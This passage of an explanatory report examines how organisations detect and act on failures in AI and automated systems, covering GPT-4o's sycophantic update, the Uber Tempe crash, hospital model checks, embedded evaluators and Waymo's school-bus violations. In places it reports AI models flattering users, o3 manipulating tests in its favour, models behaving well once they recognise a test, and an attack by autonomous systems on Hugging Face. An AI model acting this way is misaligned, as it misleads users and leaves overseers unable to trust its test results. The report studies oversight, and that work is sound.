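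Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the faulty replies. The company says users' reports helped it isolate the faults. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

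The company's status notices show that its diagnosis remained unsettled. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, minutes before announcing that the causes were known and countermeasures were in place. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September. The first fault had lasted 30 days before it was fixed. The dates and percentages are Anthropic's own, and outsiders have no logs to check them against.

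### How well the monitoring methods have been tested

Organisations choosing a monitoring tool have little published evidence to rely on. Naveed and colleagues' November 2026 review covers 94 sources, 78 of which present a method or tool. Forty-five of these 78 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Only two of the 94 sources describe monitoring for concept drift, which input monitors cannot detect by themselves.

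Most of the 45 are company websites, and a company may have tested its product without publishing the results. The count therefore shows how little a buyer can check, not that the tools fail. Some companies cite usage figures instead. One reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that its product has monitored over ten billion model outputs, but neither figure shows how many failures the tools found or missed. The evidence is thinnest for language models and agents, where 46 of the 50 sources come from outside the academic literature. Two of the reviewers each classified half of the sources, so they may have misclassified a few, but hardly enough to account for the difference between 45 and nine.

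Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors by deliberately inserting faults. The clinic could take a copy of its system, delete the new tablets from some patients' lists, misspell drug names in some searches and cut the last line from some drafts. It could then record which faults the monitors detected, how long they took, and whether staff traced each one to the right layer. These results would be a far better guide than a list of customers. The test would still cover only faults that somebody had thought of, so it might miss cases like Anthropic's, where engineers removed their workaround because they believed the fault behind it was gone.

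## How organisations act on warnings

Detecting a fault prevents no harm until somebody acts on the warning. Someone has to notice the warning and find out what it means, and someone with the authority to stop the system has to accept the consequences of stopping it. At the University of Michigan, nurses who had to deal with sepsis alerts complained about them, and the hospital paused the alerts. Warnings are more likely to go unheeded when one group sees the problem, another decides what to do, and the harm falls on people outside the organisation.

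### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

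The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Results on stored test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test measured sycophancy, and although OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, their work was not yet part of the release process. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about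 its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy.

The people who could stop the release received this warning but decided that good test results and happy users mattered more. OpenAI now calls that decision wrong. Willison (2025), an outside commentator, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

The A/B test deserved less weight than OpenAI gave it, because it could hardly have detected this fault. The effect of any result on the odds that an update is faulty is

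odds after = odds before × P(result if faulty) / P(result if sound).

OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. If users are as likely to approve of a flattering model as of a sound one, their approval doesn't change the odds that the model is flattering. The test was still useful evidence against faults that annoy people, such as garbled text. But it gave almost no reason to discount a tester's impression that the model's manner had changed, especially as OpenAI had used similar approval to train the update.

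Still, a company that stopped every release that made a tester uneasy would stop many good ones. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Holding back all 35 for further study would prevent up to 8 bad releases and cause 27 needless delays. This would be worthwhile if a bad release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay (27/8). OpenAI's account does not include the number of sound updates that also worried its testers, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

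Delay and harm to users also affect the company making the decision differently. A delay would have denied users memory improvements and fresher data, and the staff who built them would have noticed at once. The flattery harmed users, some of whom were asking for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI says it had not made a primary focus.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

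Public evidence on whether these changes worked is thin. In OpenAI's later comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found that GPT-5 gave fewer replies that encouraged emotional dependence than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's deployment simulation also tracks such replies, which are related to sycophancy, but the rate it forecast for GPT-5.4 was only a third of the real rate. These results concern the models and the measurements, not whether a worried tester can now stop a release. The best evidence on that would be a list of releases delayed by testers' doubts, with what further study found in each case.

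### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

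| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle and at first predicts that she will stay still |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
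| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 miles an hour |

On these facts alone, the crash appears to have had technical causes. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have interfered with Uber's radar. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

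Uber expected such faults in an experimental car and relied on the operator to catch them. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It traced all three to inadequacies in Uber's safety culture, the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety.

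Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made recording easier, but the remaining operator had more to do and no longer had a colleague beside her. If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away a ninth of the time. The actual benefit of a second person could have been larger, because few people would watch television next to a colleague, or smaller, because the second person also had a screen to look at.

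Uber could have discovered the phone use, because its cars had cameras facing the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber's disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate how common the problem was. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so if the supervisors had shared the work evenly, each could have watched ten minutes of video per operator in less than three hours a week. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

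Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, emailed the head of the division and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018). He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that backup drivers lacked proper training. Fortune (2018) adds that he called for a culture "rooted in safety". Smart Cities Dive reports that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that drivers had to take over every one to three miles. Miller also listed incidents that he said Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the pavement.

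The crash came five days after the email, which is a short time to reorganise a testing programme, so it does not show that the executives ignored the warning. Uber's failure to investigate the incidents is stronger evidence against it, because they happened earlier and each was a chance to find the faults. Investigating them would have needed someone with time and training, but the division had no safety department, although it employed more than 1,000 people. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager and had no experience of safety management.

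Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and did not resume for nine months. When it did, it put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that alerts an inattentive driver within seconds. It also set up an independent safety department. Its engineers changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay switched on, and removed their own system's pause before emergency braking. Uber could have made several of these changes earlier for a fraction of what the nine-month stop cost, though nobody deciding on staffing in 2017 would have had that comparison.

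### How many hospitals check their tools

Uber had the recordings but seldom looked at them. The American Hospital Association's annual survey of information technology provides figures on how many American hospitals look for problems in the predictive tools they buy, though these figures vary a good deal between publications.

Of the 2,425 hospitals that answered the 2023 survey, 1,696 used predictive models (MedTech Dive, 2025). Of those 1,696, 61%, or about 1,000 hospitals, checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same percentage but wrongly states that all 2,425 hospitals used the models, which would mean almost 1,500 had checked accuracy. It also reports that 44% checked for bias.

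For 2024 there are three sets of figures. All of them cover only hospitals that use predictive models.

| Analysis | Year | Checks accuracy | Checks for bias | Monitors after release | For how many of its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | 62.6% | 45% | not given | Most or all |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 70.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% | Most or all |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% | Most or all |
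| ASTP | 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% | Any |

The highest figures, from ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, include any hospital that checked at least one of its models. Healthcare Dive (2025) reports them on the same basis. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. The stricter count serves patients better, since the looser one could include a hospital that checked only its sepsis alarm.

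The two stricter analyses still differ by four or five percentage points. Everson's figures are between 92% and 93% of Huang's for all three activities. This could be because Huang's team left out the 7% or 8% of hospitals that gave no clear answer, while Everson's team counted them as not checking. This is a guess based on the numbers, and differences in weighting could also contribute. In both analyses, between 42% and 47% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 did not monitor most of them after release. Huang's figures, which use the same method for both years, also show a real improvement from 2023.

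Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of the hospitals did all three kinds of check for most of their models, while 32.6% did none. Of those that did none, 28.2% were already using generative AI, such as software that drafts messages to patients. By that count, nearly a quarter of the hospitals in the study with generative AI had no consistent checks on their older and simpler models.

Poorer hospitals use fewer of these tools. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Bielick and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that critical access hospitals, rural hospitals and hospitals serving deprived areas also check their models less often. A shortage of money and staff is part of the explanation, but small hospitals also have too few cases to check a model quickly, which money cannot fully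 solve. A hospital with 20 cases of sepsis a year would need more than four years to collect the 92 or so cases needed for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity, and by then the supplier would probably have changed the model. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data and that suppliers provide ready-made tools for local checks.

ASTP found that three-quarters of hospitals hold several groups or people accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Doctors and engineers may be sharing the work sensibly, or each may assume the other is doing it. More worryingly, Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The rise may partly reflect a change in the survey or in who answered it, but a hospital that does not know who built a model will have trouble getting it repaired.

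Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, usually through the person in charge of information technology, and about half of hospitals did not answer in 2024. The figures show whether a hospital says it checks its models, but not whether a bad result ever led it to change or switch one off. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and likewise found weak monitoring after release, unclear accountability and large differences in hospitals' capacity to oversee AI.

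### What people who monitor AI complain about

Companies outside medicine report similar obstacles. Rao and colleagues collected them at three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from the AI Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These add up to 216, although the text gives a total of over 250. The hosts took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers sorted the comments and extracts from published papers by theme.

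Participants described pressure to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes are dangerous, and customers who will not pay extra for monitoring. They found that having people check outputs was expensive and that qualified checkers were hard to hire or train. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts may become overconfident because it does not know what it is missing.

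Several comments concern what happens after a monitor finds something. Participants asked who is responsible for repairing a fault, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another participant said the plan for handling an anomaly was unclear. An organisation that hasn't settled these questions can spend heavily on detection and still fail to act on a warning. A standing committee like the one that oversaw CHARTwatch at St. Michael's Hospital is one way to avoid this.

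Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect (searching where data is easy to get) and Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it). Both apply to the GPT-4o update, because user ratings were plentiful and OpenAI had trained the model to earn high ones.

The workshops are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are. People who attend a meeting about monitoring probably care about it more than most, and over half of those at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. Rao and colleagues also do not count how many people named each obstacle.

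Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, uses two cases to describe ten ways of organising predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when a machine will need repair. Specialists often had to interpret the forecasts together, change their working routines and refine the rules for improving the system. Herrmann argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Two cases from industrial maintenance cannot show how often rules fail to do so in a hospital or an AI company, but Uber's phone rule is a clear example. Every operator learned it in the first week of training, but Uber did not check compliance regularly or penalise violations consistently.

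### Two theories of organisational failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights, but because each flight had returned safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In this theory, when people depart a little from a standard and nothing bad happens, the departure can become the new standard without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

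Uber's supervision of its operators fits this well. Collisions and phone violations had become routine, and the cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Such a record is weak evidence of safety, even though it feels reassuring. If none of the trips had killed anyone, the upper bound on the risk, by the rule of three, would be one death in about 17,000 trips. If each trip was ten miles long, human drivers would cause one death in about nine million trips at the 2013 national rate. The record therefore could not rule out that the cars were 500 times as dangerous as an average driver. Some of the trips also had two operators, so they were little evidence of the risk with one.

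The theory explains other parts of the crash less well. Removing the second operator and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking were deliberate decisions, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber came to them gradually. The division also lacked a safety plan, so in some areas it had no standard to depart from. The theory fits the GPT-4o update even less well, because OpenAI followed its release process. Its published principles discouraged sycophancy, but the process had no test for it and no rule that a tester's doubts must stop a release.

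The second theory comes from studies of what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute these organisations' success to five habits, which the table compares with the two cases.

| Habit | GPT-4o update | Tempe crash |
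|---|---|---|
| Treating small faults as signs of larger ones | Decision-makers set aside testers' unease | A manager complained that incidents went without prompt investigation |
| Distrusting simple explanations | Good average scores stood in for good behaviour | An easier tablet seemed to make a second person unnecessary |
| Knowing what happens in daily operation | Staff watched early use and users' feedback over the weekend | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings |
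| Being able to recover from mistakes | The old version was back within about two days | The operator was the last safeguard, with no backup |
| Letting the people with most expertise decide | User approval outweighed expert testers | A manager without safety experience was in charge of safety |

OpenAI was bad at acting on a warning before release but good at recovering afterwards, while Uber was weak at both. Normalisation of deviance does not capture this difference. The comparison also suggests where companies could improve, since they can practise both acting on warnings and recovering afterwards.

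But a lack of these five habits will seem to explain almost any accident, because investigators look hardest for missing habits after something has gone wrong. Uber's division probably lacked the same habits on the many days when nobody died. A fair test would score many organisations on the habits before any accident and then compare their records. The theory is also based on organisations with stable equipment and long training. Sailors on an aircraft carrier repeat the same landings for years, whereas OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so its testers had less time to learn how the model normally behaves.

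Commercial pressure, as well as habit, can affect any of these decisions. Workshop participants named competition as an obstacle to monitoring, and Vaughan argues that production pressure and scarce resources played a large part in the shuttle disaster. Uber's move to one operator let it put more cars on the road, and OpenAI had an update that users liked. Better habits might have helped, and so might a rule that made someone other than the product's managers responsible for approving these decisions.

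### The case against heavier procedures

More checks can also lead to deaths by delaying useful tools. If CHARTwatch caused the whole half-point fall in the death rate at St. Michael's, which is doubtful, a six-month delay on a ward that treats 2,000 patients a year would have meant about five more deaths. Nobody would have traced them to the committee that asked for another review. Strict requirements could also keep useful tools out of hospitals that cannot afford to test them, although Bielick and colleagues reply that a hospital that cannot check a tool safely may be better off without it.

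Approval procedures can obstruct monitoring. One workshop participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study of how people use a system, even when the study is exempt from the rules on human subjects. By then the company may have replaced the model, so the results would apply to one no longer in use.

Some paperwork reveals no problems because it involves no checks. A March 2018 Arizona order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for verifying the statements. The NTSB criticised Uber for not asking operators to sign the phone policy as a separate document. A signature seems unlikely to have changed much for an operator who already knew the rule, but a supervisor who watched ten minutes of video would probably have seen her looking down.

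These objections apply to procedures that produce documents, and much less to giving someone the time to look for problems and the power to stop the work. They also suggest choosing checks according to how easily the organisation can undo a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw a model in a day, so a small trial with close monitoring may protect users better than months of review, provided the monitoring covers the right behaviour. Even then, nobody can take back advice that a user has already acted on. Uber could not undo a collision, so it needed its second operator and working brakes before the car went on the road.

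When reviews never find a problem, the system may be sound or the reviewers may be missing its faults. Managers can tell the difference if they record every check, including those that find nothing, and occasionally plant a known fault to see whether a warning about it reaches someone who can stop the system. If the same committee repeatedly fails to pass on warnings about planted faults, the organisation can remove that committee's step with little loss.

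## Independent evaluators, incident reports and legal duties

A company that tests and monitors its own product also decides which problems to look for and which results to publish. Outside evaluators, members of the public who report incidents, and regulators can check parts of that work, but the company controls most of the information they depend on.

### What an outside evaluator needs

Even a short test can find a dangerous ability in an AI model, but it may miss others, so it cannot show that the model has none. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR still caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, but expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

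Evaluators also need enough access to the model. Someone who can use only the public product cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that the company might later remove. Without the model's written reasoning, evaluators may not learn that it behaved well because it classified the task as a possible test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. She adds that testing an agent's model alone may miss the effect of the surrounding software, which could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

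Without a company's training logs, past transcripts and alerts, an evaluator may be able to make a model misbehave in a test but cannot tell whether it has already done so in actual use, or why. To investigate an incident, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. It would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedy would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

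Finally, evaluators need the freedom to publish. Suppose a company hires five evaluators to test a model that has a serious fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the company chooses which reports to release, it can almost always release a favourable one. The public would learn almost nothing from that report, even if every evaluator was honest and competent.

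### Testing the final model or working inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, so a model could do damage before an outsider sees it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

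Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. It argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with some of an employee's access, might have seen it in the training records or the transcripts of internal use. This is plausible, but the evaluator would also have had to choose the right records to read.

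Short tests from outside still have the advantage that other researchers can often repeat them. Few people can repeat an investigation that relied on confidential records and conversations with staff. An embedded evaluator also depends on the company's goodwill to continue the work. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners represent a regulator with a legal right to the bank's records, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

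### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the phrase "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace, internal tools and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

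OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic can redact material in preset categories, and decides what falls into them |
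| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months: find out whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
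| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks: judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examine the inner workings of models to monitor and repair training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request delays. Its principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, because it protects users while the company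 repairs the flaw. Without a fixed limit, however, the company could postpone an awkward report indefinitely.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest terms for independent evaluators in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many old transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

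The committee will therefore be able to read about internal-only models while the public cannot. This gap is serious because Apollo's first argument for embedded evaluators was the danger from models that companies use before release. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo has been more critical. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a project that would cover training, tests and internal use. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think Apollo may not be able to reach a definitive result.

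The restriction weakens a finding of no fault more than a finding of a fault. If Apollo finds that one part of training rewarded a model for evading its monitors, that fault is real whatever happened in the other parts. If it finds nothing, there may still be a fault in a part it didn't see. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training contains a single fault, which is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. Examining one part perfectly and finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 47%.

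Critics also object to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI has approved certain employees for conversations with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee worried about a superior may hesitate to speak under those rules.

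OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It does need to protect trade secrets, and as Mowshowitz notes, nobody forced it to invite these organisations in. He still concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and he thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

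### Why access is not yet evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered.

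A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the complete report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted details could help other developers to move faster, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied for the committee, in a letter of the same title, that information that should not be public could still be shared with members of parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

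Anthropic has a stronger reason to withhold the details than ordinary commercial secrecy, because details that speed up rivals could also add to the danger METR was assessing. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a public body that can keep them secret. Even if the committee received the report, the public would have to rely on the committee's judgement as well as METR's.

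METR's findings are still useful despite the redactions. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement on an important point shows outsiders that METR did not merely repeat Anthropic's opinion, but with the details missing they may find it hard to judge who was right.

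In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so the more urgent task is to produce concrete evidence. Publishing it would let companies copy each other's safety methods, and let scientists with less to gain from speed join the debate about standards. It would also let people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a lenient one without outsiders noticing. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, and says METR did not publish the prompts it used in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

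Solaiman warns that results are difficult to compare when evaluators use different methods, and that evaluators need expertise suited to the system. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also raises the question of how to make the results of evaluators' access useful. Evaluators with full access could still produce a reassuring report of little value if they examined the wrong records or could not recognise a failure in the records they saw. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

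### How an incident report becomes knowledge

The public uses AI systems every day and sometimes notices failures that evaluators, who examine a few companies for a few months, did not look for. Repairing such a failure takes five stages. Someone has to detect it and describe it well enough for others to recognise it, and someone else then groups it with similar cases, finds the cause and corrects it.

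Many incident reports describe the failure too vaguely. "The chatbot gave bad advice" is of little use to an engineer, who needs the date, the version, the user's exact words, the reply and what happened next. Users usually cannot see the version or the server, which is partly why Anthropic took weeks to separate its three overlapping faults in 2025. Grouping reports by cause is also difficult, because identical replies can have different causes and one cause can produce very different symptoms.

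After a correction, someone has to check whether the failure has stopped, as Waymo's difficulties with school buses show.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, so that children can cross the road. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month after seeing media coverage.

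The best evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have cameras that record illegal passing. In November the district told Waymo that its cars had passed stopped buses 19 times since the school year began in August. At least five of these cases happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes to deal with the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

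In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars because a fault had allowed them to slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. The fix was new software, which Waymo had finished installing by 17 November, so no car had to return to a garage. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries.

The violations continued after the update. The district had recorded about 1.5 a week before it. At that rate, two school weeks would pass without a violation only about 5% of the time (e⁻³), so a complete fix would have been apparent fairly quickly. Instead, there were more violations in December and January, and the district's total passed 20. The update may have reduced the rate, but there were too few later cases to estimate by how much. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

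The NTSB's preliminary report on a case from that month found a cause that new driving software alone might not remove. The car asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A software test in which the worker answered correctly would have missed this failure.

People outside Waymo did most of the detection. A bystander's video started the federal investigation, and the school district supplied the count of violations. Waymo's cars also make recordings, but someone has to search them using the right definition of a violation to find one. The district was lucky to have separate cameras that recorded the specific behaviour. Few people who receive bad advice from a chatbot have a similar way to detect it.

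### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

The Austin cameras recorded the cars that failed to stop, but the district would also have needed to know how many times Waymo cars encountered a stopped bus to calculate a failure rate. Twenty violations would be a rate of 1% in 2,000 encounters, but 0.01% in 200,000. Waymo could work out the number of encounters from its own data, while the district had no direct way to count the cars that stopped correctly.

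Incident counts for other systems have the same problem, and also depend on how many failures people report. The number of reports is roughly

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

The table applies this to two invented chatbots.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 200 | 20 |
| Conversations | 500 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.4 | 2 |
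| Share of failures reported | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual failures per million conversations | 40 | 2,000 |

Chatbot A has ten times as many reports as chatbot B, but B fails 50 times as often per use. Comparing report counts over time can mislead in the same way. If reports rise by half in a year while use doubles, reports per use have fallen by a quarter. The system may have improved, or users may have stopped reporting failures.

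The best-known public collections of incidents are also distorted because they rely heavily on news stories. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, groups reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically in the news. Journalists prefer striking failures by famous companies, and they may cover the first fake legal citation in a court filing but not later ones. A rise in entries may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from editors.

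News reports also miss failures that no individual can see, such as the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found only by comparing thousands of patients' records. A collection of news stories can show what kinds of failure happen, and a company can turn the stories into test cases. But it is a poor basis for judging which system is safest or whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

### Combining reports from individuals

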